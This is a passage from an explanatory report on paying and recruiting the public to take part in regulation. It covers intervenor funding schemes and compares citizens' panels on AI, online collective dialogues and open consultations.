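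Reimbursing expenses is the least controversial option because nobody profits from it. But a care worker who misses work to take part would still lose her wages unless she were also paid for her time. Cohen and colleagues think some of the more sustained kinds of participation require money, while in other cases it may be enough for people to see officials acknowledge and act on their contributions. Citizens' panels often pay their members a stipend.

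### California pays after the decision

California has the largest intervenor funding scheme in the United States, according to Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*. They count 13 states with active schemes. (Their report comes partly from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that helps communities take part in utility cases, so it is not a neutral observer.)

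The state's utilities commission decides matters such as electricity prices in proceedings that resemble a trial. The law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, sets two tests for payment. Taking part without an award must cause "significant financial hardship", and the claimant must make a "substantial contribution" to the decision. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The claimant files a notice of intent within 30 days of the first conference in the case. An individual has to document that she can't afford to take part. A group can instead argue that each member's economic interest is small compared with the cost of taking part effectively.
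2. The claimant takes part until the end, sometimes for years, and pays its own bills.
3. It submits a claim with a timesheet within 60 days of the final decision, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Program*.
4. An administrative law judge, an official who presides over such cases, goes back through the record to decide what the claimant contributed and which costs were reasonable.
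5. The utility usually pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

The hardship test for groups helps with the problem Olson described, because a group can pass it even if most of its members could afford to help pay for a lawyer.

Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 1804* states that passing the hardship test "in no way ensures compensation". Judges often cut claims, for example because another party made the same argument. One group told Westbrook and colleagues that it had requested the same hourly rate for the same lawyer in three cases and got three different answers. Another said the cuts seemed so arbitrary that it felt "tempted to inflate" its hours.

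A case can also end without a decision. In 2011 AT&T withdrew its plan to buy T-Mobile before the commission ruled. The commission paid the consumer groups anyway, but AT&T sued, and a court held that awards had to be tied to specific orders the groups had influenced during the case.

### Canada's telecoms regulator

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC, 2025) has a similar scheme. Applicants must have an interest in the case or represent people who do. They must also help the commission understand the issues and take part responsibly. Telecoms companies pay in proportion to their revenue, usually at least C$1,000 each, and can challenge a claim before the commission decides it. Groups can claim for staff time, lawyers and experts at set rates. Individuals can claim only costs such as travel and photocopying, so the care worker could claim her bus fare but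 not the evenings she spent writing.

Many awards are small. In 2022, the commission awarded a total of C$53,646.72 after a case about paper bills, according to the telecoms consultant Goldberg. The Canadian National Society of the Deaf-Blind got C$2,015, and the CNIB Foundation, which works with blind people, got C$15,463.97.

The main complaint is delay. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group that gets most of its funding from representing people in these cases, says decisions take nine months on average. The commission says it answered the centre's 2025 claims in an average of five months. Osman (2025) reports in *CRTC says it's trying to slash the red tape strangling public-interest groups* that the centre's executive director resigned after months without pay. The commission took until February 2026 to decide a claim the centre made in April 2025 (CRTC, 2026).

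The commission can also order payment in advance. When it consulted on the scheme in 2025, it waived the usual requirement that applicants prove they lack money. The centre asked for C$8,548.75 for about 80 hours of legal work, or about C$107 an hour. The CRTC (2025) told Rogers, TELUS and Bell to pay it immediately, a month before comments were due. The centre still had to account for the money afterwards.

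In 2026 another group, the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, asked for an advance of C$12,004.95 to take part in a case about how a complaints body charges telecoms companies. It pointed out that it was still waiting for money from earlier cases. The CRTC (2026) refused because the group hadn't explained in detail why it couldn't take part without an advance. The decision took nearly five months, and by then the group had already finished its work and applied for final payment.

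The rules have since changed to include a cap of C$75,000 and to let telecoms companies comment on the groups' plans, according to *CRTC Spent More Than $249,000 CAD on One Survey* (Blake, 2026). Consumer groups say both changes make their work harder. The cap is several times larger than any of the awards above, so it probably matters most to groups that commission research or do a lot of work.

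### Payment by the FTC and the EU

The US federal government tried intervenor funding in the 1970s. A 1975 law let the FTC spend up to $1 million a year on lawyers, experts and other costs for people who couldn't afford to take part in its rulemakings and whose interests would otherwise go unrepresented. At most a quarter of the money could go to people the proposed rule would regulate or their representatives.

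Businesses complained that the FTC was paying groups to support its own proposals. Congress was already angry with the agency over plans such as restricting television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress cut the budget and tightened the rules for the payments, which stopped soon afterwards, and in 1994 it repealed the power to make them. The scheme ended mainly for political reasons, so we can learn little from its end about whether the paid participants improved the FTC's rules.

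The EU instead gives grants to the four organisations with a reserved role in developing technical standards, including those for the AI Act. The grants let these organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), take part throughout the year without having to win an argument or wait for a decision to get the money. But each must have a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of EU countries, so a tenants' group from one city wouldn't qualify.

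No AI regulator seems to pay people to answer its consultations. The EU grants are probably the closest equivalent. Some US intervenor funding may also go towards arguments about AI's electricity use, because state commissions have to decide how utilities supply new data centres.

### The Participation Ledger

A proposal designed for AI would pay people when their contributions remain useful. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, describes a "Participation Ledger", a digital record that links what people contribute to changes in an AI system. Mushkani illustrates it with a workshop where residents use an image generator to redesign a waterfront:

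1. Residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records this as a contribution, along with the terms of consent and payment. (A sample entry elsewhere in the paper lists a fee of C$50.)
2. The developers change the system so that it shows ramps and continuous paths. They record the change with a link to the residents' contribution.
3. They also record a test, made up of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined. The new version passes.
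4. A later version fails the same test. The facilitator, acting for the community, issues a "capability voucher" that pauses the image generator until the developers fix it.
5. The people behind the test get a "participation credit" because it caught the fault. The organisation that runs the system decides what a credit is worth in money.

The ledger would give people much better feedback than a typical summary report. A resident could see which change the developers linked to her complaint and whether the problem had come back. But it records only what developers say influenced them, so they could leave out a contribution. Mushkani suggests letting community representatives co-sign changes, and chaining the entries so nobody can secretly rewrite them. Vouchers work only if the organisation has agreed to honour them.

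Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban projects, and had worked on at least three of them. Only one project clearly reported how it paid participants, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. These gaps are good evidence of poor record-keeping in those projects, but they don't show that the ledger would help. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the data format, but has not tested the ledger in a working public service or a regulator's consultation.

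Adapting it to a consultation would be difficult because nobody can rerun a comment about a draft rule the way developers can rerun a test on each version of an image generator. A regulator could still copy the first two steps by numbering each comment and listing the relevant numbers next to each change. Deciding what each comment was worth would be much harder, especially if fifty people had made the same point.

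Paying people according to their influence would also penalise those who disagree with the regulator. Illinois had this problem with its scheme for utility cases, which at first paid only groups whose recommendations the commission adopted. People interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues said this discouraged groups from making new or uncertain arguments. Since June 2026 the state has paid unless the commission finds the participation "immaterial". A regulator that adopted the ledger could likewise pay for useful evidence, whether or not it led to a change.

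### An award that comes too late

Suppose a regulator holds formal proceedings on AI software that screens tenants. A tenants' association wants to hire a statistician for $6,000 to test whether the software unfairly rejects some applicants. It needs another $2,000 for staff time and travel but has only $3,000 in the bank.

The regulator offers to repay all $8,000 after the decision. One regular participant in California's scheme calculated that payment arrives on average about 30 months after a case opens. The association is $5,000 short, so it can't hire the statistician. It contributes nothing and gets no award. A $5,000 advance would have let it take part and cost $3,000 less than the award.

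The association could try to borrow the $5,000. Groups in California told Westbrook and colleagues that they pay 9–10% interest, and one brought its banker to meet a commissioner. At 10% simple interest, a 30-month loan costs $1,250, so the association loses money even if it gets the full award. If a judge cuts the award by a quarter, the association loses $3,250, more than its savings.

One objection to advances is that a group may take the money and do poor work. Michigan reduces this risk by paying up to 85% of a grant as the bills come in and the rest after it has approved a final report. Indiana repays bills within 30 days, so if the statistician charged $1,000 a month, the association would rarely be owed more than about $2,000, which it could manage. Massachusetts can pay up to 20% of a grant before any work begins.

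Earlier payment doesn't guarantee that new groups will apply. When Maine paid at the end of a case, nobody applied. In July 2024 it launched a scheme that provides funding from the start of a case, but by May 2026 only one group had used it. Illinois granted seven requests worth $468,730 in 2025 and still had over $6 million in its fund at the end of the year. Staff and participants there said few community groups knew about the fund. In states with older schemes, the same experienced organisations tend to appear in case after case, and customers about to lose their electricity often have nobody to speak for them.

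### Who chooses whom to fund?

A regulator that chooses whom to fund can reward its allies, as businesses accused the FTC of doing. In Wisconsin, where the utility commissioners choose who gets funding, advocates said the commissioners' politics had determined whether environmental groups counted as representing the public interest.

Officials can also be too careless about whom they pay. Goldberg says in *Public participation at the #CRTC. Who pays?* that the Canadian regulator awarded hundreds of thousands of dollars to "people of questionable repute" without checking them properly. After he publicised the payments, the regulator's chair announced a review of the criteria. In 2025 the regulator asked whether applicants should have to declare that they had not engaged in hate speech. Such a rule could keep public money from extremists, but it would give officials another reason to turn down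 a group they disliked.

An independent board is a partial solution. Michigan's has five members, who can't have recently worked for a utility, have financial ties to one, or belong to a group that applies for money. The governor appoints them, so they aren't entirely separate from politics, but the board publishes its grants each year, so outsiders can look for favouritism. Indiana's board is also independent, but it doesn't publish its awards, so even regular applicants don't know who else gets money.

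Refusing to fund anyone wouldn't make the process neutral. Utilities can build the cost of their lawyers and experts into their prices, so customers already pay for the utilities' side of the argument.

### Could payment attract or pressure people?

Some people might take part only for the money. A few of Westbrook and colleagues' interviewees had seen this happen in utility cases, though they thought it was occasional. It would be a much bigger problem in an open call for comments. The fake comments on net neutrality cost the industry campaign about 50 cents each, so a regulator that paid $20 per comment would be offering fraudsters 40 times that. Fees therefore suit people whom the regulator has invited or whose identity it has checked, such as nurses at a workshop on diagnostic systems.

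Payment can also put pressure on people who need it. Someone with an overdue electricity bill may agree to describe how an automated system wrongly cut off her benefits, even if she would rather not talk about it again. Mushkani warns that people may accept terms they would refuse if they had more power. But people short of money are also the most likely to stay away if they aren't paid. A reasonable approach is to pay a modest fee that doesn't depend on what participants say, and to let them skip questions or leave early without losing the fee.

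### Effects on welfare benefits

A fee can reduce the benefits of the people it is meant to help. Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for disabled and older people with little money, generally ignores the first $85 of a person's monthly earnings if she has no other income. It then falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. If a regulator pays her $300 in one month and the fee counts as earnings, she loses

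($300 − $85) / 2 = $107.50

So she keeps less than two thirds of the fee. If the regulator instead holds four meetings in different months and pays $75 for each, she keeps all of it. Other benefits have different rules, so organisers should tell people how the fee might affect their benefits before they agree, and let them decline it or take only expenses. Governments could also exempt such fees by law so that people don't have to work this out.

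### Can governments afford it?

Even a small fee becomes expensive when many people answer an open call. Paying $82.50, the assumed cost of answering three questions, to each of the 241 individuals who answered NTIA's call would have cost about $20,000. For the 9,313 individuals who answered OSTP's call on the AI Action Plan, the total would have been about $768,000, and the offer would have attracted many more responses. Twenty advances of $5,000 to groups that represent affected people would cost $100,000.

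A government could fund these payments by charging the largest AI developers in proportion to their revenue, as Canada does with telecoms companies, rather than using taxes. The developers might raise their prices to cover the charge, but it would be tiny compared with their revenue.

Michigan's board argues that its grants save customers far more than they cost. It gave two groups a total of $150,700 for one electricity case and estimated the savings at $124 million. The board has an interest in reporting a high figure, and other parties, such as the state's attorney general, may deserve much of the credit. But if the two groups were responsible for only 1% of the savings, their share would still be $1.24 million, about eight times the grants. Most AI consultations don't set a price, so a regulator would struggle to make a similar calculation.

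The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2025), whose members pay for the Canadian scheme, told the CRTC that other countries don't reimburse participants and instead make it easier to take part, with simpler comment forms and plain language. It is wrong about reimbursement, since the American schemes do reimburse participants. Its cheaper alternatives are still worth having and would help more people than a fund for a few dozen groups, although they wouldn't give those groups the money to hire a statistician.

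## Do citizens' panels include people whom open calls miss?

People have to find an open call themselves, whereas the organisers of a citizens' panel write to randomly chosen people. In early 2024, Belgium's government brought together 60 Belgians recruited this way to discuss AI. Twelve of them (20%) were 65 or older, almost exactly the share the organisers wanted. In Canada's open survey on its AI strategy, 5% of the people who gave their age were 65 or older.

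### How a civic lottery works

Organisers choose a panel by civic lottery, a random draw that they adjust so that the group resembles the population. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes each stage:

1. The organisers drew 16,200 names from a commercial database of three million residents and posted a letter to each. Half the letters went to people in poorer circumstances, who reply less often, and the organisers also wrote to extra young people.
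2. People could sign up online, by email, by phone or by post, and 1,170 did (7.2%).
3. From these, the organisers picked 60 to match targets for age, sex, region, language, origin and socioeconomic situation. They excluded politicians and party employees.
4. They offered each member €320, free lunches and childcare for children under 12. Anyone who lived more than 100 km away got a hotel room.
5. On the first weekend, members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and questioned experts.
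6. On the second, they discussed in small groups what they would and wouldn't want from AI in areas such as work, health and defence.
7. On the third, experts commented on the drafts, and the members voted on nine key messages.

Panels usually end with recommendations. The Belgian organisers asked for a broader "vision" because they expected technical proposals to go out of date quickly.

All 60 people turned up at the start and only three dropped out, but the panel was more educated than the organisers had intended. Of its members, 47% had gone beyond secondary school, compared with a target of 41%, and 17% (ten people) had a lower secondary education or less, compared with a target of 22%.

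### What balancing leaves uncorrected

An example with assumed numbers shows why a lottery reduces self-selection without removing it. Organisers invite 10,000 people, 4% accept, and 50 of those get a seat. Graduates make up 40% of the population, and 7% of them accept, compared with 2% of everyone else. A fifth of each group is keen on AI, and keen people are six times as likely to accept as the rest of their group. The organisers ask about degrees but not about interest in AI, so they can match the population's share of graduates, by giving them 20 of the 50 seats, but not its share of keen people.

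| Group | Invited | Accept | Seats after balancing | Seats in a true cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates keen on AI | 800 | 168 (21%) | 12 | 4 |
| Other graduates | 3,200 | 112 (3.5%) | 8 | 16 |
| Non-graduates keen on AI | 1,200 | 72 (6%) | 18 | 6 |
| Other non-graduates | 4,800 | 48 (1%) | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 50 | 50 |

If the organisers had drawn 50 names at random from the 400 volunteers, graduates would have had about 35 seats. Balancing reduces that to 20, their fair share. But people who are keen on AI still hold 30 seats, three times their share. Non-graduates who aren't keen get 12 seats, up from 6 without balancing, but their fair share is 24.

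Organisers can reduce the problem further by asking volunteers about AI and balancing the panel by their answers, as those of a British panel did in 2023. But they would still be choosing from the 1% of uninterested non-graduates who said yes, and those 48 people probably have freer weekends, or more confidence, than the 4,752 who didn't.

A lottery can also miss a group because it is small. If 1% of people have lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm, a random panel of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Seeking those people out works better. Manchester Metropolitan University set up a People's Panel for AI in Greater Manchester for "traditionally marginalised" residents. The team held roadshows in community centres, recruited people there and gave them two days' training (Crockett, Latham and colleagues, 2023, *Building Trust*). Such a panel is more likely to include a tenant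 rejected by screening software, though it isn't a cross-section of the population.

### Fewer people, far more time

A panel takes much more of each person's time than an open call does. At seven hours a day, the Belgian panel's six days come to 42 hours, about 15 times the 2.75 hours needed to answer three of NTIA's questions. At those rates, the panel's 60 members gave about 2,500 hours in total, and NTIA's 241 individual commenters would have given about 660.

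The fee was about €7.60 an hour, and the organisers paid it only after the whole panel finished. A care worker who usually works weekends could easily have lost more in wages, and the free childcare did not help someone looking after a disabled parent.

In return, the organisers removed most of the other obstacles to taking part. Members didn't have to find out about the consultation themselves, work out what a notice meant or write a submission in the required form. Those who found writing hard could make their points aloud, in their own language, and ask an expert about anything they didn't understand. This help probably matters more to people with little schooling than the fee does.

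### Panels on AI since 2023

| Panel | Members | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, November 2023 | 11 | Four days | Seven recommendations |
| Belgian citizens' panel, February to April 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Nine key messages |
| Gen(Z)AI, Canada, November 2025 to March 2026 | 100, aged 17 to 23 | Four forums, each with a day online and two in person | 17 recommendations |
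| AI Youth Juries, Ireland, report in June 2026 | 48 young people | Six juries, each on a different issue | Recommendations from each jury |

Of the four fees, only Belgium's is easy to find, and none of the organisers seems to have published a full budget.

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, held the UK panel alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Members went to public talks on the summit's fringe, tried AI tools and watched the summit by livestream. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, write that the group included carers and tearoom owners as well as retired engineers and civil servants. Tearoom owners rarely respond to open calls on AI. The panel asked for a global body in which citizens and governments would oversee AI together. It also wanted developers to keep something like an aircraft's flight recorder for their models and share the contents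 when things go wrong.

Connected by Data (2024) cites the panel as proof that the public can understand AI quickly and "for relatively little cost". The claim about speed is believable, since the members produced sensible proposals after four days, but the claim about cost is hard to judge without a figure.

Research centres at McGill and Simon Fraser universities ran Canada's panel, Gen(Z)AI. Its forums discussed chatbots in Toronto, reliable information in Montreal, privacy in Vancouver and age checks in Halifax. A recommendation needed the support of at least 90% of the forum. The Toronto forum, for instance, recommended that social media and search companies give users an easy way to switch off built-in AI.

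Hayes and Linley-Mota (2026) explain in *Gen(Z)AI* that the lottery balanced participants by gender, sexual orientation, ethnic identity and Indigeneity within the provinces that held forums. They don't list education or income, or say how many people they invited or how many volunteered. So an outsider can't tell whether the forums reached young people who work in warehouses or mostly students who already followed AI policy. The report also prints the participants' names, so joining a panel brings some exposure, though nobody can tell from the report who said what.

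The Irish juries went further than the others on the environment. According to the National Youth Council of Ireland's *NYCI AI Youth Juries Report* (2026), they supported keeping a moratorium on new data centres until the country has strong safeguards on energy and water.

### Who chooses the speakers?

Whoever organises a panel decides what its members discuss and whom they hear from. Petit and Oleart watched the Belgian panel in person and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that it mostly built support for policies the EU had already chosen. "Citizenwashing" is their word for using a panel to make a settled policy look like the public's choice.

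They report that the panel had more than 40 experts, mainly from universities, consultancies and business, but none of the trade unionists or digital-rights campaigners who were criticising the EU's AI Act at the time. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When a member remarked that speakers on AI in warfare kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator cut in and called on someone else, though an expert briefly addressed the point later. The organisers also thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed their choice of speakers for the last one.

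That last change makes the panel's own survey awkward to interpret. The organisers asked members the same questions before and after, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The Belgian members may have become less afraid because they understood AI better. Tennison and Davies saw a similar change in the UK panel after people had used the tools and discovered their limits. But the Belgian members could also have been responding to speakers who were favourable to AI, and a survey without a comparison group can't distinguish between these explanations.

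Still, the panel's conclusions support the charge of citizenwashing less than the choice of speakers does, because they did not simply endorse EU policy. Petit and Oleart say the economic proposals mostly aimed to encourage investment and keep taxes low. But the members also wrote that monopolies in AI "are not sustainable in the long run", suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining, and wanted artists compensated for AI works based on theirs. According to a press text published by Press Club Brussels, there was a gap between the members' concerns and the AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment.

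Organisers can tilt a panel against the industry too. The Waltons Trust, which makes grants to reduce children's harmful screen time, helped fund Gen(Z)AI, and the director in charge of those grants sat on the project's advisory board. None of the four experts at the Toronto forum on chatbots was from a company that makes them, and nobody from such a company was there to respond when participants described chatbots as addictive by design. The participants may well be right, and many spoke from experience.

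Governments also frame open calls, as critics of Canada's complained in 2025. But a commenter can ignore the questions and the government still receives her text, while a panel member depends on the moderator to let her finish. Panels could reduce this problem by letting members pick some of the speakers or by asking groups that disagree to approve the list. Publishing the speakers' names, as Gen(Z)AI did, at least lets outsiders check the selection.

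### What the online voters added

Gen(Z)AI combined its forums with an open call. The organisers put each forum's recommendations on a website run by the civic technology company Make.org, advertised the site on social media, and let anyone in Canada vote and comment. The *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* (2026) counts 4,364 participants, 5,931 comments and 15,974 votes, an average of fewer than four votes per participant.

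The online results validate the forums' work less than the organisers suggest. For example, 94% backed the Toronto recommendation on switching off AI, but only 239 people voted on it, and they had selected themselves, like the respondents to any open call. At least 90% of the Halifax forum wanted an anonymous digital token to prove a user's age, compared with 73% of online voters. The forum's members may have changed their minds after hearing the experts, or they may have differed from the online voters from the start.

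The comments were more useful than the votes. People left 720 comments when asked what else deserved attention. Of these, 28% were about AI's use of energy and water, 16% about jobs and 10% about artists' work. None of these topics was the subject of a forum. Many people also wanted to ban generative AI, at least for children, which goes well beyond anything the forums proposed. Asking an open question after a panel is an inexpensive way for organisers to find out what they left off the agenda.

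### Online collective dialogues

Make.org's users voted on proposals that other people had drafted. In an online collective dialogue, participants write statements themselves and vote on one another's. Software looks for statements that people from different groups agree with.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this method to write rules for AI assistants. They ran it three times with members of the US public, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run had these stages:

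1. A few hundred people read about the issue, wrote short answers to open questions and voted on some of the other answers. Software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest.
2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, turned the answers with the broadest support into draft rules.
3. Experts corrected the draft.
4. A second group of participants commented on it, and the team revised it again.
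5. A third, larger group voted on the final version.

To find the answers with the broadest support, the team gave each one a score equal to its agreement in the least favourable group:

B = min over g of a_g

where a_g is the share of group g that agrees. Two answers from the vaccine dialogue show the effect. The question was what an AI should do when people disagree about a vaccine.

| Answer | Overall agreement | Agreement in the least favourable group |
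|---|---|---|
| Give all the information and refer people to the US public health agency | 55% | 46% (people under 34) |
| Say that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55% | 51% (non-religious people) |

A simple vote would have been a tie, but on this score the second answer wins.

Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000, or less than $7 a person. Overall support for the finished rules was 75% to 81%, and at least 70% in every group by age, sex, religion, race, education or party. That is impressive for the price, but support is high partly because the method favours statements that hardly anyone minds. A rule that matters enormously to the 2% of people who use a screen reader but slightly annoys everyone else will score badly.

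The team matched participants to the census but recruited them through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for money. The participants were therefore not a random sample of the public, and they couldn't include anyone without internet access. Konya works for Remesh, which runs the voting platform, so he had an interest in a good result.

Later research casts doubt on whether the software finds agreement. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) studied Polis, a similar tool that Taiwan's government has often used. People post statements of up to 140 characters and vote agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply to each other. Polis groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements each group supports most. A Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one try because it saw no connection between the statements the tool had labelled a consensus. Its leader thought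 people could reach consensus only by talking in person.

Connor's underlying point seems right, although one association's experience is weak evidence against a tool with many users. People who all choose "agree" accept the same sentence, but they may have different reasons and might change their minds after debating it. Collective dialogues therefore work better as a quick poll on ideas from the public than as a replacement for the Belgian panel's three weekends.

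### Can sixty people speak for everyone?

Voters don't elect the members of a citizens' panel and can't vote them out. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". If a panel made the decision, everyone else would have to defer to strangers.

The lack of a mandate is a strong objection to panels that make decisions, but the AI panels only gave advice, which requires no more of a mandate than a trade association needs to write a comment. It becomes a problem when a government announces that "citizens" want something because a panel said so. Even if members were chosen perfectly at random, a percentage from a panel of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and one from a panel of 11 would have a margin of about 30. Officials should therefore pay more attention to a panel's reasons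 than to its votes. If they also want a mandate, they can put the panel's proposal to a referendum, as British Columbia did in 2005 after a citizens' assembly on its voting system.

Governments can also ignore panels. Belgium's panel had little chance of changing the AI Act, the most important law on its subject, because EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. According to Petit and Oleart, a foreign ministry official guaranteed that the members' work would reach politicians, which is a weaker commitment than promising a response. No government seems to have published a point-by-point response to the British, Belgian or Canadian panels.

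The European Commission says it did better with a panel on another subject. In May 2025, 150 randomly chosen Europeans finished discussing the EU's next long-term budget. The Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget* says their ideas "profoundly shaped" the proposal it published in July, and lists measures that match their recommendations. Those measures may not have come from the panel, because officials had presumably drafted much of the seven-year budget before it finished. Australia's government made a similar list for comments on responsible AI, which raises the same doubt about their influence.

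On 7 July 2026, researchers and civil society groups launched the Citizens' Track on AI in Geneva, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to give citizens' panels a more regular audience. The co-organisers include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly (Connected by Data, 2026). The track doesn't run a panel itself. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes it as a link between the UN's talks and public deliberations already taking place around the world, with a collection of examples and a case for a permanent body. Its launch paper also calls for more money for democratic AI projects, according to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026). The organisers are outside the UN, so governments have no duty to answer what they pass on. The next dialogue, in 2027,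 will be a first chance to see whether any governments respond.

Another objection is that only a panel's members benefit from it. The Belgian members learned a lot about AI and became more confident that citizens could develop a vision for the future. The other 1,110 volunteers got nothing, and the members were surprised at how little the Belgian media reported on their work. Tennison and Davies would spread the benefits by holding many small discussions through unions, school boards and patient groups, about the AI systems that affect each group. This would reach more people and suit decisions such as whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic system. It is less suitable for a national law, because someone would have to combine hundreds of local conclusions and could easily leave some out.

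### Panels and open calls compared

Konya and colleagues put the cost of a citizens' assembly at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The table is based on an assumed cost of $300,000 for a panel of 60. For an open call, it is based on the assumption that an official paid $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each response.

| | Open call | Citizens' panel | Online collective dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
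| Who can take part | Anyone who hears about it | Only people who are invited | People the organisers recruit online |
| Number of people in the AI cases | 73 to over 11,300 | 11 to 100 | Over 1,500 in each run |
| Depth | From one sentence to a long report | Several days of learning and discussion | Short answers and votes |
| Organiser's cost per person | About $10 | About $5,000 | About $7 |
| Duty to respond | For significant comments on proposed US rules, but rarely elsewhere | Only what the organiser promises | Only what the organiser promises |

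A government could run 30 collective dialogues or read 30,000 comments for the price of one panel. A panel is worth the money mainly when a decision depends on values, such as how much privacy to give up for age checks, and when people need time to learn before they can give an opinion. An open call is better for finding facts that only a few people know. A nurse who has seen a diagnostic system fail three times can send her evidence to an open call on the day she hears about it. If she had been in the Belgian database, her chance of a seat on the panel would have been about 1 in 50,000.
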